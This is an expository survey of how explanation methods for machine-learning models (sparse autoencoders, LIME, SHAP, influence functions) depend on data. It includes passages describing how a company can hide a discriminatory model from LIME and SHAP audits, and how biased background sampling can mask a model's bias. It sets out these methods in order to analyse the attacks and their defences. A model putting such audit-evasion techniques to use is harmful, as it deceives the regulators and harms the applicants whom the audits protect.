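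The directions have to be learned from the language model's activations, because the model does not store them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes running the model over text from the Pile, a large public corpus, saving the activations at one layer, and fitting the autoencoder to 5 to 50 million of those vectors. Researchers also use text to label the features, often by showing another language model the passages that activate a feature and asking for a description. A labelled feature thus depends on the model and on one or two collections of text, which may differ from the model's training text.

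*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, examines how much the corpus matters by comparing two autoencoders for the same small chat model. They had identical settings and were each trained on 400 million tokens (word pieces), one from the Pile and the other from chatbot conversations. On conversations, the chat-trained autoencoder reproduced 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile-trained one 75%. On the Pile, the chat-trained one reproduced 74% and the Pile-trained one 81%. With only one autoencoder per corpus, random variation could explain part of the gap, though it would be an odd coincidence for each to do better on the kind of text it was trained on.

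O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, went further and trained autoencoders only on medical text, using about 195,000 clinical questions and answers. Their autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2 models explained 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones of the same size, and had features for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. They attribute this to the limited number of features in an autoencoder, which go to whatever is common in the corpus. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, while an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

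The objective used to train the autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the best possible features for a data set must meet. One is that no feature is active only when some other feature is active. Real autoencoders met these conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar to it. Dorrell argues that some odd patterns in the features come from the objective and are not evidence about the network.

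### Same model, same text, different features

Even with the corpus fixed, the features may not come out the same twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the *random seed*, which sets the starting weights. They then paired up the features of the two runs one to one. A pair counted as shared if both the directions that detect the feature and the directions that write it back had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. For Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000, only 30% were. Across nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a run still appeared in no other. Some of these had perfectly good descriptions, so being easy to interpret doesn't make a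 feature reproducible. (Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can get plausible descriptions too.)

Earlier results appeared more consistent across training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training runs were robust across two seeds, although changing the seed also changed the text samples. Paulo and Belrose note that previous studies with over 90% overlap used fewer features and a different rule for switching them on. Their tests confirm that both differences affect the overlap.

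The overlap between seeds also depends on the corpus. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on each of several corpora and counted the features they shared. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% matched when the text came from the model itself, against 13% for FLAN, a collection of instructions that differs from the model's training text. In five other models, the model's own text never gave the highest overlap, and ordinary web text did at least as well.

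Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features more consistent, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at both sizes, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features.

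Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most reassuring evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because they used 16,384 features and a looser test that compared only the directions that write features back. Most features came back in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were often triggered by fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, the unstable features also spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. This suggests that the seed mostly affects how an autoencoder divides up a region that really is in the model, so an explanation that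 cites one unstable feature depends more on the seed than an account of what the layer contains overall.

An *attribution graph* uses gradients to predict how changing one of these features will affect the features at the next layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the highest-scoring features. Switching off one feature changed which features were kept at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, which the usual graph does not account for. Li's version reselects the features after each predicted change. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature weights from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

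But when Li put the predicted features back into the model, the more accurate version was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form would change. When a feature enters or leaves the selection, the decoded activations change more than the language model's own activations do. An explanation that includes such a feature change is accurate about the autoencoder but overstates what happened in the model.

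## Model-agnostic explainers: which data they query the model with

A model-agnostic explainer works only with a model's inputs and outputs, so its builder has to choose which inputs to send. These can be real records, altered records, or synthetic points that don't describe any real person. This choice can change or even reverse an explanation when the model and the query to the explainer stay the same.

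### How LIME explains a row of a table

LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs for variations on one case, shows how this works. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how its default version handles tables of numbers:

1. Take a data set and divide each feature into four bins at its quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the records. Note the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
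2. Invent new points, 5,000 by default. For every feature of every point, pick one of the four bins at random, with equal chances.
3. Convert each bin back into a number by drawing from a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. Send the points to the model and record its outputs.
5. Give each point a weight that shrinks with the number of features on which its bin differs from the query's.
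6. Replace each feature value with 1 if it falls in the query's bin and 0 if it doesn't, and fit a weighted linear model that predicts the outputs from these ones and zeros.
7. Report the coefficients of the linear model.

In symbols, step 6 looks for the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)²

where xᵢ is an invented point, zᵢⱼ is its 1 or 0 for feature j, and πᵢ is its weight. LIME also adds a small penalty for large coefficients, which makes almost no difference at the default settings.

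The loan applicant would get a line such as "income between 25,000 and 38,000", followed by a number that applies to that range rather than to income in general. Anyone whose values all fall in the same bins as hers would get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

In the provenance entry of their fact sheet, Sokol and Flach list only interactions with the model and "sampled data". This covers steps 2 to 4 but omits the data set in step 1, which determines where the invented points can lie. They do mention, in the entry on information leakage, that quartile bins can reveal characteristics of the data. They also describe the draws in step 3 as uniform within each bin, whereas Garreau and von Luxburg, who worked from the code as of April 2022, describe the bell curves.

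### One model, opposite signs

Suppose the model is f(x) = x, with a single feature, and the query is 3.5. Assume that LIME samples uniformly within each bin, uses no penalty, and draws enough points for the noise to average out. The surrogate's coefficient is then the mean output inside the query's bin minus the mean output outside it. The weights have no effect because every point outside the bin has the same weight.

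Suppose first that the data are spread evenly from 0 to 4. The bins are 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the query falls in the last bin, where the mean output is 3.5. The other bins have mean outputs of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which average 1.5. The coefficient is 3.5 − 1.5 = +2.

Now suppose the data run evenly from 0 to 8. The bins are twice as wide, and the query falls in 2–4, where the mean output is 3. The other bins have mean outputs of 1, 5 and 7, which average 4.33. The coefficient is 3 − 4.33 = −1.33.

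The model is unchanged, so its output still rises by 1 whenever x rises by 1. But 3.5 is a fairly low value in data that go up to 8, so being in the bin containing 3.5 lowers the output compared with being in the others. Both signs are correct as comparisons, but someone who took −1.33 as advice to reduce x would lower the output.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove a general version of this calculation. For a linear model with any number of features, and with enough samples, LIME's coefficient for feature j approaches

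βⱼ = λⱼ × 1/(p − 1) × Σ_b (μⱼ* − μⱼ,b)

Here λⱼ is the model's own coefficient, p is the number of bins, μⱼ,b is the mean of the values that LIME draws in bin b, and μⱼ* is that mean for the query's bin. λⱼ comes from the model, and everything after it in the formula comes from the data set, the number of bins and which bin the query falls in. The two sources of an explanation can rarely be separated this cleanly.

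The part that comes from the data can change abruptly. With data from 0 to 8, a query of 3.9 gets −1.33 and a query of 4.1 gets +1.33, because 4.1 falls in the next bin. The part from the data can also be zero. If the data run from 0 to 7 and LIME uses five bins instead of four, 3.5 lies in the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the others. The coefficient is then 0, although the model uses only x. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a ten-feature linear model, where changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

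### How local the explanation is

The weights in step 5 are meant to keep the explanation local, but they depend on how many features share the query's bin rather than on distance. If the data run from 0 to 8 and the query is at 3.5, an invented point at 2.1 gets full weight because it is in the same bin, while a point at 4.1 gets less even though it is closer. The reduction is also mild. With the default setting that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a point that falls in a different bin from the query on every feature still has a weight of e^(−2/3), or about a half.

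This probably explains two findings that seem to conflict. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives no weight to a feature that the model never uses, but *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME gave a non-zero score to a feature that the model did not use for the cases in question. The model did use that feature for other inputs, and LIME draws its invented points from across the input space.

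A setting called the *bandwidth* controls how fast the weights shrink. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a simplified LIME that weights points by ordinary distance. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, it produced coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, even though both features matter equally. Reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature disappear from the explanation. LIME's default weights rule this out for linear models. But for a non-linear model of wine data, changing the default version's bandwidth could still reverse the sign of a coefficient.

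*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) observes that later variants of LIME differ mostly in where they sample points. GLIME samples them close to the input being explained, instead of weighting them afterwards. US-LIME favors points near both that input and the model's decision boundary. The paper's own method chooses points by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the explanation's coefficients, so each new point depends on earlier ones.

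Because the points are random, the explanation is partly random too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) runs LIME on US census data, along with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which fills in "absent" features from background data. It compares the effect of binning numeric features with the changes caused by the explainer's sampling alone. Without such a comparison, readers could easily mistake an effect of random sampling for a fact about the model.

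### Permutation importance, partial dependence and global surrogates

*Permutation importance* measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles one feature's values across records. The bank would take a set of past loans, shuffle the open-loan figures among the borrowers, and count how many more outcomes the model gets wrong. The records must have known outcomes, because accuracy can't be measured without them, and preferably the model did not train on them. The result also depends on how much the feature varies in those records. If every borrower in the set has two open loans, shuffling changes nothing and the importance is zero, even though the model's coefficient for open loans is −0.8.

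*Partial dependence* is the average output as one feature takes different values:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, the other features of record i)

A partial dependence plot needs records but not their outcomes. Suppose a bank's decision tree refuses applicants with more than two open loans unless they earn over 45,000, and approves everyone else. To plot approvals against open loans, the bank sets the number of loans to 0 in every record and averages the tree's decisions, then repeats this for 1, 2 and so on. The tree approves everybody up to two loans. Its rule puts the drop in approvals at three loans, but the size of the drop depends on the records, because approvals fall to the share of records with an income above 45,000. That share might be 30% at one bank and 80% at another.

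A *global surrogate* is a simple model that approximates the predictive model everywhere, not just near one case. The bank would run a whole data set through its predictive model, train a readable model on the outputs, and explain that model instead of the original. This requires inputs but no recorded outcomes, because the predictive model supplies the outputs. The choice of inputs matters whenever the surrogate is too simple to fit perfectly. If the predictive model is f(x) = x² and the surrogate is a straight line, the line has a slope of 4 when the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and a slope of 8 when they are spread evenly from 0 to 8.

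A global surrogate can query the model with real records, unchanged. Permutation importance mixes values from different people, and partial dependence sets a feature's value by hand. LIME draws each feature separately, so income and debt won't be correlated in its sample even if they are in the bank's records. These last three methods can all query the model about borrowers who could not exist.

### Hiding a biased model from its explainer

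Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a company could exploit this. In their scenario, the company wants to deploy a discriminatory model, and a regulator who can only query the model checks it with LIME or SHAP. The company therefore deploys a combination of two models:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

The discriminatory model f decides on real applicants, while the harmless model ψ decides on most of the explainer's artificial points.

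The company needs a detector to tell the two kinds of input apart. This could be easy for the bank, because real borrowers have a whole number of open loans, while an explainer that adds random noise will query the model with values like 2.37. Slack and colleagues trained standard random forests (collections of decision trees) to distinguish real records from altered copies. They made the copies for LIME by adding random noise to every feature, and the copies for SHAP by replacing some features with background values.

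They tested the attack on three data sets: 6,172 defendants from Florida with scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending; 1,994 US communities with their crime rates; and 1,000 German loan applicants. The model f used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. The harmless ψ used one or two decoys, which were invented features unrelated to race or, for the loans, the repayment rate as a share of income. On held-out records, the attack took the sensitive feature out of first place this often:

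| Data set | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and the decoy's went from 0.0 to 0.42.

The company could fool LIME without giving up any of the discrimination it wanted, because the combined model made the same decisions as f on every held-out record. Fooling SHAP was harder. The detector misclassified some real people as artificial points, and the combined model agreed with f on only 75 to 91% of records, so the company would have had to give up some of that discrimination. The detector also has to suit the explainer. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator has some protection if it doesn't announce its method in advance. The tests were run with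 LIME's binning turned off, so the percentages may not hold for its default version.

In these tests, LIME described the combined model fairly accurately at the points it queried, but no applicant would ever be at those points. The explanation therefore depended on a part of the model that does not make the decisions about applicants.

### Defences, and what they require

The obvious defence is to query the model with more realistic points. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) traces the vulnerability to the random noise around the query and proposes better sampling. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) uses generators that imitate the data set, which made both LIME and SHAP more robust, although the benefit depended on the generator. LIME's scores changed considerably, while SHAP's barely changed, so even a company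 with nothing to hide might get different explanations. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists similar repairs to SHAP, such as taking replacement values from data near the case being explained.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) looks for the trick itself by checking whether the model's outputs are abnormal for the inputs it received. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its altered points were more realistic. The check requires a sample of realistic cases, which can be expensive or hard to collect, and it does not address a company that uses the trick only occasionally.

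Whether realistic points are better depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) argues that LIME's synthetic neighbourhood ignores the distribution of the data, so its explanations can rest on inputs outside the model's normal use. But the paper also acknowledges that LIME has a different aim, to describe the model over the whole space of possible inputs. That could suit an engineer who wants to know what the model does with strange applications, while the regulator in the scenario above needs to know how it treats real applicants.

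Recent work has confirmed the problem but not clearly solved it. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS results almost exactly. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, and the product resisted the attack better than either score alone. However, the detectors in their tests targeted LIME or SHAP separately. They acknowledge that they did not build one for the combination, so the comparison is biased in favor of their method.

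*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack to see whether AXE, a quality measure for explanations, could expose it. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. That helps a regulator who has several candidate explanations, provided the correct one is among them.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a company can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if auditors rely on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. The review concludes that the proof limits what such audits can guarantee, not that they are useless.

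### Do model-agnostic explainers rely more on data?

Sokol and Flach expect a model-agnostic explainer to rely more on data and on the model's behaviour than a model-specific one does. This is mostly right as a claim about access. An explainer that cannot read the model's parameters needs inputs to query it with, and it usually takes them from a data set or generates them with the help of one. The counterfactual in the loan example is an exception, because the bank needed only the applicant's record.

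The data also don't have to be the model's training data. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME can work from a different data set, or from no records at all if someone supplies the edges, means and standard deviations of the bins (thirteen numbers per feature with four bins). *Cutpurse* (2026) notes that the bin edges depend on the data LIME receives, not on the model or its labels. The points LIME then sends to the model are artificial. "Data" can therefore mean records, a summary of records, or artificial points, and only records clearly fit the definition in O10.

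It is hard to defend the claim that model-agnostic explainers depend more on the data than methods that use the model's internals. LIME's coefficient changed sign when the data changed, but the integrated gradients score for income also changed sign when the baseline moved to the average borrower, even though that method uses the network's own gradients. LIME also depends heavily on the model. If a linear model's coefficients double, LIME's coefficients double too.

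It is more useful to know which data an explainer used than to know only that it used sampled data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of scoring features relies on assumptions, and they want studies to report choices such as the distribution of the artificial points. For LIME, that would include the data set used to compute the bins. If the bank retrains its model on this year's customers but leaves LIME with the records from five years ago, the explanations will combine a model of one population with bins from another. The entry "sampled data" on the fact sheet would still be accurate, but it would not reveal this mismatch.

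## Shapley values: faithful to the model or faithful to the data

SHAP, the other explainer that Slack and colleagues fooled, scores a feature by comparing the model's output with and without it. A trained model cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP has to substitute other values, usually drawn from a data set. Researchers have argued since about 2019 over how to choose these replacement values. They often describe the resulting explanations as either true to the model or true to the data, though both kinds depend on the model and on data.

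### Sharing out a prediction

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in earnings when they join. That rise can depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible joining order. In a model explanation, the features replace the members and the model's output replaces the earnings.

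Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has all of these properties:

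- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the difference between v with everything known and v with nothing known.
- *Symmetry*: two members who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a member who never adds anything gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if two games are added together, so are their scores.

The proof takes v as given. But a model has no output for an application with only some of its fields filled in, so whoever builds the explainer has to define one. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list several definitions in use and find that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

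### Two ways to leave a feature out

An *interventional* explainer fills in the unknown features from *background data*, a set of reference records, and ignores any correlation with the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for values drawn from the background. A *conditional* explainer fills in only values that go with the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

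Suppose the explainer knows only that the loan applicant earns 30,000. The interventional version tries the open-loan counts of all past borrowers, and the conditional version tries those of borrowers who earn about 30,000. (Some papers call the two versions marginal and observational.)

The two agree when the features are independent, but a small example shows how far they can differ when they are not. Let the model be f(x) = x₁, and let x₁ and x₂ both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The query is (1, 1). These are the values of v:

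| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When no feature is known, the expected output is the mean of x₁, which is 0. Once x₁ is known, the output is 1. The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The interventional explainer still draws x₁ from the whole background, so the average stays at 0. The conditional explainer draws x₁ only from cases with x₂ = 1, so the average is 0.8.

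There are two orders of arrival. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing, in both versions. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0 in the interventional version, leaving 1 for x₁. In the conditional version it adds 0.8, leaving 0.2. The averages are:

- interventional: x₁ gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and x₂ gets (0 + 0)/2 = 0
- conditional: x₁ gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and x₂ gets (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4

So the conditional explainer gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The score of 0.4 is half the correlation, which is a property of the data alone.

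The name "SHAP" can refer to either version. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional version but in practice approximated it with the interventional one.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it breaks a condition they also call Dummy, which requires a feature's score to be zero if changing the feature never changes the model's output. The score of 0.4 for x₂ breaks this condition but doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because the theorem is about v, and learning x₂ raises v from 0 to 0.8 in the conditional version. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that Shapley's axioms hold for v, but argue that applying them to the model is more natural, since the model is what needs explaining.

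Their practical example is a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to records of 442 patients with ten features. The model used only three of the features, yet the other seven all got non-zero conditional scores. They warn that in a fairness review this could lead someone to believe that a model is sensitive to a feature its makers had kept out.

They also describe a more extreme failure. The simplest way to estimate a conditional average is to use only the training records that match the query exactly on the known features. If each of a patient's values is unique in the data, any one of them singles out that patient's record. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so after averaging, every feature has the same score, however the model uses it. Averaging over similar records avoids this, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar. When Sundararajan and Najmi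 tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, the scores changed.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum reached a similar conclusion through causal reasoning. According to Sarpong and Commey, they argued that the conditional version confuses association with causation and recommended the interventional version for almost every use.

One reply is that 0.4 correctly measures something different, which is how much learning x₂ changes the expected output. This can matter to a regulator, because a lender may delete gender from its application form and still use features that track it. Gender's interventional score would then be zero, but its conditional score could reveal the link. Chen and colleagues make this argument, though they add that there are other ways to find these features, such as checking correlations directly.

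But conditional scores can also falsely indicate unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes training a classifier to predict people's protected group from the Shapley scores of a model's decisions, and treating success as evidence of unequal treatment. Suppose a model uses only x₁, which is unrelated to gender, while x₂ is correlated with both x₁ and gender. The conditional score of x₂ varies with x₂, so the classifier could predict gender better than chance even though the model's output is unrelated to gender. The classifier could not do this with interventional scores, because x₂ would always score zero.

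### Inputs that could not exist

The main objection to interventional scores is that the explainer queries the model with combinations of values that never occur. In the two-feature example, it may keep x₂ = 1 and draw x₁ = −2 from the background. Among real cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four standard deviations from the mean. This is harmless when the model is f(x) = x₁, but a more flexible model may behave strangely where it had no training data, and its outputs there would affect the scores. Slack and colleagues' attack relied on the same weakness.

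Chen and colleagues credit Frye, Feige and Rowat with a version of this objection. Sarpong and Commey attribute another to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management and held that the interventional version can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. Aas and Jullum also contributed to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023), which warns that assuming independence can produce incorrect explanations when features depend on one another. But "incorrect" there means a biased estimate of the conditional score, a standard that someone who wanted the interventional score has no reason to accept.

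A defender of the interventional version can reply that the model's output for a strange input is still part of how the model works. If the correlation is raised to 1, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, so a model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ make the same prediction in every real case. At (1, 1), their interventional scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while both have conditional scores of (0.5, 0.5). The conditional scores don't show the only difference between the models, which matters if we want to know what the formula uses but not if we care only about behaviour on cases that can occur. More data could not settle this, because the disagreement is about what an explanation of a model should describe.

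Conditional scores are also harder to compute. The explainer needs the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every set of known features it considers, and it usually has to estimate these distributions from the training data. Olsen and colleagues compared six families of estimators. They recommend assuming a particular distribution if it is nearly right, and otherwise using either a generative model or a regression model similar in form to the predictive model. In each case the explanation depends on an additional fitted model, and if that model fits badly, the scores are not faithful to the data either.

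### What interventional scores take from the data

Interventional scores ignore correlations, but they still depend on the background data. In a linear model with coefficients βⱼ and background means μⱼ, each known feature contributes βⱼxⱼ to the expected output and each unknown one contributes βⱼμⱼ. Learning feature i replaces μᵢ with xᵢ, whatever else is known, so the change is the same in every order:

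φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

With all past borrowers as background, the loan applicant gets −0.5 for income and −0.8 for loans, as in her standardised breakdown. Now suppose the bank keeps the same coefficients and application but uses only refused applicants as background, whose average income is 28,000 and who average 3.5 loans. Her scores become 0.05 × (30 − 28) = +0.1 for income and −0.8 × (3 − 3.5) = +0.4 for loans. Her three open loans now count in her favour because she has fewer than the average refused applicant.

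In non-linear models, Shapley values can depend on more than the means of the background data, and a small sample may represent those other properties poorly. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) note in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that some explainers in the SHAP software pick 100 records at random when the background data set is larger than that. They show how a company could exploit this sampling.

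In their scenario, an auditor finds that a model gives different average outputs to two groups, say women and men. The company claims that features other than gender account for the gap. To check, the auditor wants to average the Shapley scores over women, with men as the background, so that the scores add up to the gap. For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of each group. It picks the women at random but favours men who, when used as the background, give gender a small score. It also makes sure the model's outputs for the chosen men resemble those for all men, because the auditor has the outputs for all men and can test for a mismatch.

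The attack reduced the sensitive feature's score by up to 90% without changing the model. On one set of income data, gender went from the most negative score to sixth place. An auditor who recalculates the scores from the supplied background records will get the same misleading result, so reproducing an explanation is not enough to verify it. The auditor would have to choose the background records independently.

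The formula above implies that this attack would fail on a linear model. Gender has one value for all the women and another for all the men, so its score is the same whichever men the company picks. The company needs a model in which the effect of gender depends on other features.

### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the application, and they tested this on linear models. The first predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the features to be explained. Its interventional scores were zero, but its conditional scores were not, and they reduced the relative importance of the other features. The conditional explanation of an unchanged model therefore depends on which extra columns the analyst includes.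 The same happens in the two-feature example, where x₁ scores 1 when explained alone and 0.6 when the analyst adds x₂.

Next, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of default as a weighted sum, to loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

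The linear formula nearly guarantees this result, because setting a feature to its mean removes βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) from the log odds, which is its interventional score. The experiment still shows that the two rankings differ enough to matter on real loans, but not that applicants could act on either, since the data included features such as age, which applicants can't change.

The conditional version did better in an experiment on gene expression in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response by summing their values and adding noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few from any group of correlated features. Ranking the genes by their average conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them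 by interventional score, at every position in the list. A biologist looking for genes to test does not care which of several correlated genes the model kept, so spreading credit among them helps. But conditional scores also give credit to genes that have no effect, so a high score is a reason to test a gene rather than evidence that it causes the response.

They then changed the model instead of the explainer, replacing the Lasso with an *Elastic Net*, which has an additional penalty that favors spreading weight across correlated features. The Elastic Net's interventional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso's interventional scores, and did about as well as the Lasso's conditional scores. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

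In the two-feature example, if the model f(x) = x₁ is replaced with 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, the interventional scores at (1, 1) are (0.6, 0.4), the same as the original model's conditional scores. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether x₂'s 0.4 comes from a correlation the explainer estimated or from a weight the model uses. The bank would need to know which it was if the law forbade lenders to use x₂.

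### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default. In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey call the debate "live". For tabular data, they recommend reporting interventional scores, and discussing conditional ones when the correlation is structural, as when one column is calculated from another. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has "become standard" and does not consider the interventional one. The paper estimates the scores with models pretrained on tables, so an explanation may also depend on data unrelated to the bank or its borrowers.

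The complaint about unused features has also been raised against global importance scores, which measure how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy across a whole data set. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that under one common definition, a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other feature. Few features in a real data set would meet both conditions.

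The choice of version may matter less to the people who read the explanations than the theoretical dispute suggests. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight Shapley variants. These included conditional scores, scores with a fixed baseline of zeros or averages, and scores whose background contained only records with particular model outputs. Over 3,735 case reviews, no variant reliably made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. Conditional scores did raise participants' confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 1.6.

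This is a reason to be careful with conditional scores, but their treatment of correlation may not be the cause. A fixed baseline of averages, which ignores correlation, raised the odds by about 1.5. The study also used fast approximations of all eight variants, and the conditional one was among the least accurate. Its top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary interventional version.

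*TreeSHAP*, a fast method for models built from decision trees, adds to the confusion because it has two settings. Sarpong and Commey say these give different scores whenever features are correlated. The interventional setting needs a reference data set, while the path-dependent setting needs only the trees, which store how many training records went down each branch.

A study that completed Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist would show which version it used, because it would have to report the background distribution, the definition of v, and the known weaknesses that apply. In their example, they use interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records from the training data to explain a credit-risk model with 14 features. They also warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores for these two features would be the most likely to change under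 the conditional version.

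## Explaining by training examples: similarity and influence

SHAP uses past records to fill in missing values, but the applicant never sees those records. Other explainers show her the records themselves. "We refused you because of these three borrowers" sounds clear, but it could be a claim about any of these:

- *resemblance*: a person comparing the application forms would find these borrowers most like her
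- *representation similarity*: the numbers that the model computes internally for these borrowers are closest to the ones it computes for her
- *influence*: the model's output for her would have been different without these borrowers in the training data

Suppose the bank held one past borrower's record back from training to measure the model's accuracy. He might match the applicant in every field, and a neural network might represent the two almost identically. His influence on her refusal is still zero, because training never used his record.

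### A dog that helped a network recognise a fish

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found a case in which influence differs from both kinds of similarity. They trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. One was a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel. The other was Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, with only its last layer retrained. They chose a fish image that both classified correctly and estimated how much each training image had helped or hurt each classifier's prediction.

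In the support vector machine, a training image's influence closely followed its pixel similarity to the test image. Fish close to the test image mostly helped the prediction, dogs close to it mostly hurt, and distant images had almost no effect. In the Inception network, pixel distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful images were dogs. The network's internal features for these dog images were very different from those for the test fish, so a search for similar images by either pixels or features would have missed them.

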